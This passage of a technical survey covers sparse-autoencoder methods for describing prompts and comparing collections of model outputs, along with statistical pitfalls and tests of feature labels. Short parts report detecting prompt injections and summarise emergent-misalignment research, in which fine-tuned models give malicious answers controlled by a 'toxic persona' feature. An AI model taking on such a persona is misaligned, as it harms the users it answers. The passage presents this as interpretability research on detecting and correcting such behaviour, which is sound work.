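The choice of whose turns to train the SAE on also matters for describing prompts. When Der and colleagues trained only on the assistant's turns, the error on users' turns was 1.5 to 3 times as high as on the assistant's. In one late layer, the error was 0.272 on users' turns and 0.088 on the assistant's. Training on both reduced the error on users' turns in that layer to 0.101.

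### Telling texts apart and describing them

In one of Der and colleagues' examples, the model replies, "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95", when the correct answer is 88. One of the strongest turn-averaged features was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The strongest token-level features concerned digits and arithmetic, and none concerned errors. The turn-averaged feature might fire on all such puzzles and have received its label because the model usually gets them wrong, so the example doesn't show that it detects errors. Der and colleagues also chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast.

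For a broader comparison, they listed the labels of the 128 strongest features in each of 2,000 turns. They ranked token-level and nested features by either their sum or their maximum over the turn. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the order of features within a turn, so ranking by sum gives the same list as ranking by mean.

In the first test, a language model received one list of labels and ten texts and had to pick the text that the list described. The other three tests measured how completely the labels described the turn. For these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a summary of each turn with 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intended audience. Sonnet 4.6 also acted as the judge, choosing the more complete of two lists in the second test and ranking all five in the third. The last test used no judge and instead measured the similarity between vectors computed from the labels and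 the summary fields.

| Feature list | Correct text among ten | Pairwise wins | Average rank (1 is best) | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Token-level, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

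Token-level features were much better at identifying a text, and turn-averaged features were best at describing it, which fits the low-pass argument.

However, the size of the advantage in description is uncertain, because it depends on the judge and on how the researchers prompt it. In one check, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged list 83.1% of the time when it wrote its whole answer. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer for it, a common way to get output in a fixed format, it chose that list 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed the opposite pattern, choosing the turn-averaged list 82.7% of the time when the researchers started its answer and 62.7% when they did not.

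The labels may matter as much as the features. Claude labeled turn-averaged features by reading whole turns, each with a single strength for the feature, and token-level features by reading texts with individual tokens highlighted. The token-level labels therefore often describe tokens, as in "Structured outline tokens: bullets, section markers, list items". A judge comparing labels with a summary of the whole turn may prefer turn-level wording even if both features respond to the same thing. The similarity test also relies on these labels, and its gap between turn-averaged features and summed token-level features is only 0.016. Relabeling the token-level features from whole turns would show how much of the turn-averaged features' advantage comes from the wording.

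The tests also gave conflicting results for the nested SAE, whose summed features lost most pairwise comparisons but came second in similarity to the summary. The evidence that turn-averaged features rank first is therefore stronger than the evidence for the rest of the ranking.

Turn-averaged SAEs also appear to work on much longer texts. Der and colleagues applied theirs to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the average length in training. For a financial report, the strongest features covered stocks, investment funds and macroeconomics, while the summed token-level features did not cover macroeconomics. However, Der and colleagues show results for only two documents, which they chose from about 50.

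### Tracing influence between turns

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others while a model processed a text. With token-level features, each feature at each token is a separate node, so the graph grows with the length of the text. For a 250-token conversation with 10 turns, analyzed at four layers, using one node per feature per turn instead reduces the number of possible nodes from about 128,000 to about 5,000.

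The weight of the connection from feature A to feature B is

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{T_A} \sum_t a_t\,(u_A \cdot g_t),$$

where $T_A$ is the number of tokens in A's turn, $a_t$ is A's strength at token t, and $u_A$ is its decoder direction. The vector $g_t$ describes how sensitive B's average reading is to small changes in the activation at token t. A turn-averaged feature has the same strength at every token, so its weight is that strength multiplied by the average sensitivity.

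One test used a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of different instructions and eight user questions, each about one of those paragraphs. With turn-averaged features, the relevant paragraph's share of influence was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The turn-averaged graph was easier to work with but no better at locating the relevant instruction, since token-level and nested features gave nearly the same increases.

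In another case, a 14-turn conversation, a model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Der and colleagues traced the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. With token-level features, the trace led instead to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The example is a single conversation, and they assembled the final graph by hand.

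They also checked the weights by adding a small amount of a feature's direction throughout a turn and measuring the effect on later features. They tested the 40 strongest connections in each graph across 300 conversations. The effect almost always had the same sign as the weight. Averaging makes the graph easier to read but less accurate. The weights correlated less strongly with the size of the effects for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds. Turn-averaged features also accounted for the smallest share of the model's computation, and nested features for the largest.

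### Token-level features that persist

Another approach keeps one code per token but trains some features to stay active across neighboring tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) labels 20% of the features "high-level". These features alone must roughly reconstruct the activation. An additional term in the training loss makes their code at each token similar to their code at the previous token, and makes their codes for different texts dissimilar. Without the comparison between texts, features that never change could satisfy the similarity requirement.

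On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, about the same as ordinary designs, and probes on its codes identified a text's subject more accurately. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the loss term with a simple penalty on changes between tokens, accuracy on this task fell by 7 percentage points in a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Features that stay on throughout a text are useful for averaging because averaging dilutes them little.

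A fixed 20% may not match how long features really persist. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let the SAE learn a duration for each feature. If $a_t$ is a feature's strength at token t, the decoder receives a running average,

$$h_t = \lambda\,h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\,a_t,$$

with a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. At λ = 0, this is an ordinary SAE. At λ = 0.9, a token's contribution halves about every 7 tokens, and at λ = 0.99 about every 69. The value at the last token is thus a pooled code in which recent tokens count more, and training sets the length of the window for each feature.

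Most features learned short durations, and a small group learned long ones. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. Probes using the slowest features did nearly as well as probes using features chosen with subject labels. Slow features also preserved evidence of a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text that an AI agent reads. A probe trained on slow features at the end of the hidden instruction still detected a signal up to 350 tokens later, when performance with fast features had fallen toward chance.

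Luo and colleagues also trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that the high-level and low-level features did not clearly differ in persistence. On Pythia-160M, the high-level features changed more abruptly from token to token than the low-level ones, the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues had reported. On Gemma 2 2B, both teams found the high-level features smoother.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) attributes the problem to an assumption in ordinary SAE training that the concepts at one token are independent of those at other tokens. Its alternative method splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

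### Sentences and reasoning steps

Research on how models reason often analyzes units of text longer than a token but shorter than a turn. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over each sentence of a model's written reasoning and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features. They wanted a short list of reasoning behaviors and assumed that each sentence mainly serves one to three of them. The quality of the categories leveled off at about 10 to 20 features. A dictionary this small can usefully classify sentences but cannot reconstruct their content in detail.

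*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that reconstructs the text of a reasoning step instead of activations. The encoder is a small language model that reads the step together with everything before it and produces a sparse code. A second language model receives the earlier text and the code and must write out the step. Because this model already has the earlier text, the code only needs to contain what the step adds.

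These step-level codes predicted the length of a step to within about 2 tokens on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with about 26 for token-level SAE codes combined by a small transformer. This is unsurprising because a step-level code has to contain enough information to write the step. Predicting whether a step is correct is a harder test, and on the same problems the step-level codes were 79–81% accurate, compared with 74% for the combined token-level codes and 70% for always guessing the more common answer. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the combined token-level codes were the most accurate at 86.9%, compared with 82.7% and 86.2% for the two step-level versions. The encoder is a separately trained model, so its features describe the text of a step and only indirectly the internal state of the model that wrote it.

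### Predicting the neighboring passage

Because an average still contains some surface detail, Wang and colleagues varied the training target as well as the input. They split texts into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, ran each chunk separately through Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and trained three kinds of SAE on the chunk averages:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the chunk it encodes.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighboring chunk from the same document.
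- Joint-Chunk does both, using only the first half of its features for the prediction.

Two neighboring passages usually share a subject but not their exact wording, so predicting one passage's average from the other's should favor features for the subject. Much of the neighbor's average is predictable, since an ordinary neural network without a sparse code explained about 68% of its variance.

The comparison included an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, both trained on the same billion tokens with the same number of features. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and, for each feature, showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated it. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept and no simple rule about wording or format explained the pattern. About twice as many Mean-Chunk features as BatchTopK features qualified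 (34.8% versus 17.2%).

The retrieval test was to find another chunk of the same document among 749 candidates that shared little vocabulary with the query. Cross-Chunk codes placed the right chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the averaged codes of the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level SAEs. The test closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, which gives Cross-Chunk an advantage that may not carry over to other kinds of search. Cross-Chunk also did best at classifying scientific papers by field, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years than those used to train the classifier.

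The gap was largest on passages in which someone gives up a plan and tries another. After a language model had rewritten these without cue words such as "wait", a Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of them, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. But the rewriting also removed the specific words that had activated the token-level features, and there was no matching step for Mean-Chunk. The token-level features therefore depended on those words, but the gap should be smaller on ordinary text. On the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, the Temporal SAE detected the most.

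Wang and colleagues also calculated a combined score for detecting reasoning without cue words and rejecting passages that had the cue words but not the reasoning. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored 59–64%, BatchTopK 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because it would miss every real case and correctly reject every false one. Joint-Chunk's advantage over this baseline is a modest 9–14 percentage points.

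Their data also allow a direct comparison between encoding first and averaging first. They encoded 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields and measured how often a paper's nearest neighbors came from the same field. They also classified later papers using their nearest neighbors among earlier papers, and computed a silhouette score, which is higher when the fields form separate clusters.

| Code for each paper | Neighbors from same field | Accuracy on later papers | Silhouette |
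|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, encoded then averaged | 66.7% | 74.5% | 0.086 |
| Temporal, encoded then averaged | 67.8% | 74.4% | 0.102 |
| Mean-Chunk, averaged then encoded | 66.6% | 73.6% | 0.068 |
| Cross-Chunk, averaged then encoded | 70.6% | 77.4% | 0.100 |

Mean-Chunk did no better than averaged BatchTopK codes on any of the three measures, so averaging first did not by itself make the codes better at grouping papers by field. The gains came from predicting the neighboring passage. Mean-Chunk did nearly match the averaged codes on the first two measures, and it used only about 128 active features per paper, while an averaged code includes every feature that fired on any token.

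## Comparing collections of prompts by their features

With one vector per prompt, researchers can compare collections of prompts feature by feature. For example, they can compare the questions a chatbot refuses with those it answers, or a new model's responses with its predecessor's. They don't have to guess the differences in advance, because each of the dictionary's tens of thousands of features is a candidate. But with so many candidates, some of the differences they find will be due to chance or irrelevant to their question.

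### From two collections to a ranked list

The researcher encodes and pools every prompt in collections A and B. Then, for each feature i, they subtract B's average pooled value from A's, or do the same with firing frequencies:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{p \in A} \bar{z}_{p,i} - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{p \in B} \bar{z}_{p,i}, \qquad \delta_i = f_i^A - f_i^B.$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of prompts in A, and $f_i^A$ is the share of them in which feature i fires on at least one token. The researcher sorts the features by either difference, uses the labels of the top features to form hypotheses about how the collections differ, and then checks these hypotheses on new text.

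The ranking should allow for chance variation. Suppose each collection has 1,000 prompts. A feature that fires in 3% of A and 1% of B differs by two percentage points, or about 3.2 standard errors. A feature that fires in 52% of A and 50% of B also differs by two points, but only by about 0.9 standard errors. Dividing each difference by its standard error therefore ranks the first feature higher. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that ranking by firing frequency alone works badly. That ranking selected features that were always on, and the top token of each was "the".

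What a difference describes depends on which model produced the activations:

| Comparison | Source of the activations | What a difference describes |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of prompts, one model | That model | How its state differs between the sets |
| Texts by two writers or models | A separate model that processes both | How the texts differ, as that model encodes them |
| One set of prompts, before and after training | Each version of the model | How training changed the model's state |

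### Analyzing text with a separate model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran all texts through a single "reader model", Llama-3.3-70B, whoever or whatever wrote them. They used Goodfire's SAE for layer 50, which has 65,536 features, and took each feature's maximum over the text. They chose the maximum over the mean because they wanted to know how strongly a property appears anywhere in a text, but they did not test other pooling rules thoroughly. To compare collections, they recorded only whether each feature fired at all.

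They then shortlist the 200 features with the largest frequency differences and relabel them using examples from the data. A language model condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and a language-model judge decides which responses have each hypothesized property.

Comparing features did not clearly beat asking a language model directly on texts with known differences. One test used chatbot responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. The top five features matched the true tone with an average score of 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for a description by GPT-5. For movie genres, the features scored 0.75, compared with 0.90 for GPT-5.

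Jiang and colleagues' main finding on unlabeled text came from comparing the responses of Grok-4, an xAI model, to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models of the time. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the next model and invited further interaction 46 points more often. One of their two language-model baselines also found the 46-point gap in invitations, so that part of the result did not require an SAE.

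The SAE method used fewer tokens than the baselines. Comparisons among many models took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE method and 25.3 and 27.5 million with the baselines. In comparisons between two sets of responses, the baselines used about twice as many tokens. The saving grows with the number of comparisons because each response is encoded only once. However, these totals count a token processed by Llama-3.3-70B the same as one processed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two may not cost the same.

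The judge checked the hypotheses on the same responses used to generate them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) used 500 new prompts instead and improved the language-model baseline. The two methods' hypotheses were then about equally accurate, but the SAE's were more literal. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that one used more tables, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that one fine-tuned model's responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

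Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma that had been fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this, because the responses in the test never stated the assumption. A reader model's features describe the text as the reader processes it, so they cannot reveal parts of the writer's internal state that leave no trace in the text. A sarcasm feature that fires in Llama on a response by Grok-4 also does not show that Grok-4 has a matching feature.

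Rerunning a complete conversation, including any system prompt, through the model that wrote the responses reproduces the activations it had while writing, apart from rounding, because activations depend only on the model's weights and the tokens so far. This requires the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Researchers at OpenAI had this access when they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning. They measured how much each feature's average activation increased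 on 44 prompts, then averaged the increases over nine misaligned models.

They then steered the model with the decoder direction of each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding these directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature that fires on the speech of morally questionable characters. The average increase in its activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

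The average change helped narrow down the candidates but was a poor guide to their importance. When features were ranked by average increase, the toxic persona feature came tenth, and the other nine features that best controlled misalignment came between 31st and 573rd.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with a better control. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, so that changes due to medical or legal content alone would cancel out. Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest increases seemed unrelated to alignment, and a feature's rank did not correlate with the effect of steering it.

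In three of the models, steering with features chosen by their labels produced misaligned answers 2.2–4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.06–0.2% for random features from the same top 200. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general reason why a feature's rank is not enough to predict the effect of steering with it. An intervention can move an activation in a direction in which it never varies across natural prompts, so we cannot predict the intervention's effect from data on those prompts.

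The OpenAI study was also a favorable case, because the researchers already knew about the bad behavior, they had prompts that elicited it, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But the researchers used the prompts to test which features caused the behavior.

### Correlations and clusters within one collection

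Pooled features can also reveal patterns within a single collection. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of features that often occur in the same texts although their labels seem unrelated. They scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)},$$

where P(i) is the share of texts that contain feature i and P(i,j) the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they occur only together. Suppose ten of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and all ten contain emojis, as do ten other texts. The score is then ln 50 / ln 100 ≈ 0.85.

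Researchers tested the method by mixing a few texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules with slang, into a collection of ordinary texts. The planted correlations appeared among the high-scoring pairs of features. A language model asked to find correlations did so inconsistently. When 1% of 10,000 texts were planted, it found the baseball correlation in all ten batches of 1,000 texts but the Croatian one in only one batch. With the SAE method, a person still has to search the candidates for interesting pairs. There are about 2.1 billion possible pairs for 65,536 features.

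Jiang and colleagues used the same approach to find a flaw in training data for the chatbot Tulu 3. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with features for hope in the responses, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. The chatbot used the phrase most often when a problem had several parts and a character, and sometimes used it even in coding tasks.

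They could cluster 960 synthetic news paragraphs by topic, sentiment, time frame or writing style, using only features with relevant labels. When they clustered real tweets labeled by sentiment or emotion, the clusters did not match those labels, and neither did clusters based on ordinary text embeddings. They suggest that this is because each feature counts equally and neither the SAE nor the language model was trained to give similar texts similar codes.

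Clusters can be useful even if they don't match human categories. Jing and colleagues joined mean and maximum vectors for mathematics problems and their solutions, then sorted the problems into ten clusters. They arranged each cluster from easy to hard and drew each training batch mostly from one cluster. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six benchmarks from 49.5% to 52.5%. When they used raw activations instead of SAE codes, the average was 50.3%.

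They chose which problems to include in a separate stage, based on how training on each problem would change the features, not on the pooled codes. Combining both stages gave a score of 52.6% and reached a target accuracy in 42% fewer training steps. The pooled codes came from Qwen3-1.7B, so they describe how that model encodes the problems, not how the trained model does.

### How many differences arise by chance

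If a researcher tests all 65,536 features at the usual 5% level and the two collections do not differ, about 3,277 features will still appear to differ significantly. Overlap between features does not change this expected number, but it makes the actual number vary more from sample to sample. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 truly differ. Even if the tests find all 100, they will also flag about 495 others, so 83% of the discoveries will be false.

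The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of one or more false discoveries below 5%. A feature needs a p-value below 0.05/65,536 ≈ 7.6×10⁻⁷, or a difference of about 4.9 standard errors instead of 2. With 1,000 prompts in each collection, a feature that fires in about 10% of prompts must differ by roughly 6.6 percentage points to pass, compared with 2.6 points without the correction. Jiang and colleagues required a difference of only 3 points for their shortlist, so it could include some chance findings. The Grok-4 gaps of 20 and 46 points are far too large to be due to chance.

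Exploratory work can tolerate some false discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share among the accepted features to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of all m tests, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. With q = 10% and 65,536 tests, the first 100 features pass if the hundredth p-value is at most 0.00015. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to depend on each other only in certain ways, which is doubtful for SAE features. Carlson instead limits the probability of making a chosen number of false discoveries or more, using a resampling method that accounts for the dependence between features.

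Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tests whether each feature is relevant to a label by comparing it with an artificial copy. The copy has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A feature passes if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy does. In a small model, 129 of the 512 most active features passed when the label was the sentiment of movie reviews. Failing such a test does not show that a feature is irrelevant, although Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

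Shuffling is a simpler check. The researcher randomly reassigns prompts to A and B, recomputes all the standardized differences, and records the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, a difference between the original groups that exceeds 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be due to chance, regardless of how the features depend on each other. Carlson recommends similar "placebo" groups for checking whether a testing procedure reports too many false discoveries.

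These calculations treat each prompt as one independent observation. Tokens in the same prompt are not independent, because they share a topic, an author and a format. If a prompt has T tokens and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of an average over tokens is 1 + (T − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent tokens. With T = 200 and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 20.9. A hundred such prompts contain 20,000 tokens, but their average is only as precise as an average over about 957 independent tokens. A difference that appears to be 4.9 standard errors when tokens are treated as independent is then about 1.1. Pooling the tokens in each prompt first and counting each prompt once avoids this error. If many prompts come from the same template, user or document, it is better to treat each of those sources as one observation.

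### Differences in topic, length and format

A feature can fire more often in one collection of prompts than in another for reasons unrelated to the property being studied. Suppose 80% of the harmful prompts in a study concern chemistry, but only 20% of the harmless ones do. A chemistry feature fires in 90% of chemistry prompts and 10% of others, whether or not they are harmful. It will fire in 74% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones, a gap of 48 points. Collecting more prompts with the same mix of topics only makes the gap more statistically significant.

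In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), an SAE-based method applied to speeches in the US Congress reported the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as one of the best predictors that a speaker was a Republican (p < 0.001). This hypothesis failed further testing. The phrase is procedural, so its frequency may depend on a speaker's role in the session.

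A difference in length can produce many such features at once, because longer texts give every feature more chances to fire. If a feature has a 0.1% chance of firing on each token in both collections, independently of the other tokens, it will occur in about 7% of responses of 68 tokens and 39% of responses of 496 tokens, the two average lengths that Kempf and colleagues measured. Guo and colleagues compare prompts only within groups that share the same task, answer and number of tokens. When they combined the groups, differences between answers and lengths accounted for most of what a typical probe had learned.

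Format can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues found that malformed special characters were 35 points more common in GPT-OSS-120B's responses than in any other model's, one of the largest differences they found for that model. The malformed characters are really in the files, but they may come from the software that saved them.

The best remedy is to match the prompts. A researcher comparing two models can give both the same questions, and a researcher comparing two sets of prompts can use pairs that differ in only one respect, such as tone. The researcher then subtracts the pooled vectors within each pair and tests whether the average difference is zero. If a language model rewrites only one prompt of each pair, its style becomes a new confound, so it should rewrite both. If matching is impossible, the researcher can compare prompts within each topic and length range and average the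 results. In the chemistry example, the difference within each topic is zero.

To protect against chance findings, the researcher can select 200 features on one half of the prompts and test only those on the other half. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/200 = 0.00025, or about 3.7 standard errors. With 500 prompts per collection left for testing, the firing rate of a feature that fires in about 10% of prompts must differ between the collections by 6.9 percentage points to pass, only slightly more than the 6.6 points needed when testing all the features on all the prompts. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of each difference, because the selected features ranked highly on the first half partly by luck.

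If this check uses language-model judgments instead of feature frequencies, the number of judgments limits how small a gap it can detect. According to *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), doubling the held-out judgments reduces the smallest detectable gap by only about 30%.

Held-out prompts from the same source have the same confounds, so the chemistry feature would also pass this check. To rule out such confounds, the researcher needs prompts in which harmfulness and topic vary separately. Jiang and colleagues similarly wrote new prompts to find out what made Tulu 3 use its phrase.

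## Whether a feature does what its label says

Researchers interpret a list of top features by reading the labels, which a language model usually writes after seeing the passages where each feature fires most strongly. A label such as "threats" can mean that the feature fires mainly on threats (precision), that it fires whenever a text contains a threat (sensitivity), or that it pushes the output of the model being studied in a matching direction, for example toward a warning or a refusal (effect). A feature that fires only on English threats containing the word "kill" is precise but not sensitive, and a feature that detects every threat may still not affect the reply.

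| Claim | Evidence against it | Common tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The feature fires on text without the concept | Predicting firings from the label; inserting typical words into unrelated text |
| Sensitivity | The feature stays inactive on text with the concept | Writing new texts with the concept; paraphrasing texts that activate the feature |
| Effect | Changing the feature's strength does not change the output as expected | Ablation; steering |

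### Predicting firings from a label

In the usual test of precision, a language model judge uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on those tokens.

Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that such tests can give a bad label a good score. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens, and its label mentions only Socrates. A random sample of passages will probably contain neither, so the judge will predict "inactive" every time and always be right. Yes-or-no tests also ignore how strongly a feature fires, so they cannot detect a label that describes only the weak firings.

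Zhang and Wang sort texts into low, middle and high groups by how strongly they activate the feature, then show a judge one text from each group. The judge must rank the three using only the label, and random guessing gets the order right one time in six. They checked this test on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct label with one that swapped the middle and high groups. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, but on yes-or-no scoring it did so for at most 22.

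Their starting point is that features should serve as "atomic interpretable units", with one concept per feature and one feature per concept. Averaging the scores of all features hides failures in the ones that matter most, so they also group features by dominance, which is a feature's share of the total strength in a code:

$$\rho_i = \frac{z_i}{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m}.$$

Features with a high average dominance tend to be the largest entries in a mean feature vector. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant for JumpReLU SAEs, the design used in Gemma Scope. If anything, then, the labels at the top of a list sorted by mean strength are slightly less reliable than the others.

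### Texts that should activate a feature

Testing a feature's sensitivity requires new texts that contain the concept. If researchers write these texts from the label and the feature doesn't fire, they cannot tell whether the feature missed the concept or the label is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by not using the label. They collect 15 short passages in which a feature fires, give them to GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

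In early trials, GPT-4.1-mini also received the feature's label. The new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels cover much more than the feature detects.

Most features did well in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. But among 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters confirmed that the texts were mostly not the cause. Without knowing where each text came from, they judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

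Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce feature absorption, a known cause of missed firings. At a fixed width, SAEs with more active features per token were more sensitive.

These averages probably make the SAEs look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 passages or often stopped firing on passages shortened to about 20 tokens. This removed 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The new texts also imitate known examples, so they don't test the whole concept. The "living room" feature that failed on French text could score perfectly if all its examples were in English.

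### Supposed reasoning features

Labels for abstract concepts are harder to verify because text that expresses the concept usually contains characteristic words. Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and selecting the features that differ most between the two. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to words like "wait" and "therefore".

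They cut texts into chunks of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each chunk. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they selected the 100 features with the largest standardized difference between reasoning and non-reasoning text. They then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text. In some versions, they put three of these words at the start, scattered them through the text or used them to replace other words. In others, they inserted two-word or three-word phrases, or words with their usual context.

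Each feature's score is the largest rise in its average activation that any version produced, divided by the standard deviation. Between 45% and 90% of the features scored at least 0.2, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That threshold is low, and taking the best of several versions makes it easier to pass. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the features scored at least 0.8. A few words are therefore enough to activate many of these features strongly, but not nearly all.

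For features that the inserted words did not activate, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what the feature detects and search for counterexamples in up to ten rounds. A counterexample was either a non-reasoning text that activated the feature above half its maximum on the reasoning texts, or a paraphrase of a reasoning text that activated it below 5% of that maximum. They found both kinds for all 248 features examined, so none met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

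This standard is demanding because a feature can track reasoning on most natural texts and still fail on counterexamples written by a strong model. Running the same search on features for simpler concepts, such as Python code, would show how often a good label passes. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast, since a model could represent reasoning with many features together.

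They offer a mathematical reason to expect this failure. Suppose an activation during reasoning is

$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where v₁ is the direction for a recurring word such as "wait", and g is spread randomly over n other directions because reasoning can take many forms. If the dictionary consists of exactly these perpendicular directions, an L1 penalty with weight λ lowers every strength by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. Let a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and n = 100. The word's strength falls from 1 to 0.75. The strengths in the other directions are typically around 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25, so at most 1.4% of that part's squared length survives on average. The code thus keeps the word and loses nearly everything else about the reasoning. A real SAE can learn other directions, including ones for common forms of reasoning, so the calculation shows only that sparsity can favor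 simple cues.

### High scores on untrained models

A good interpretability score also doesn't show that the model learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions were the models before any training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance in place of the trained weights. The researchers labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

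The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that the same token no longer had a consistent representation. The scores dropped to near chance.

The control suggests why random models do so well. Even with random weights, the word "river" starts from the same vector each time, and the layers preserve some of that consistency. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "river". The label "the word river" accurately predicts when the feature fires, but it describes something that was already in the input.

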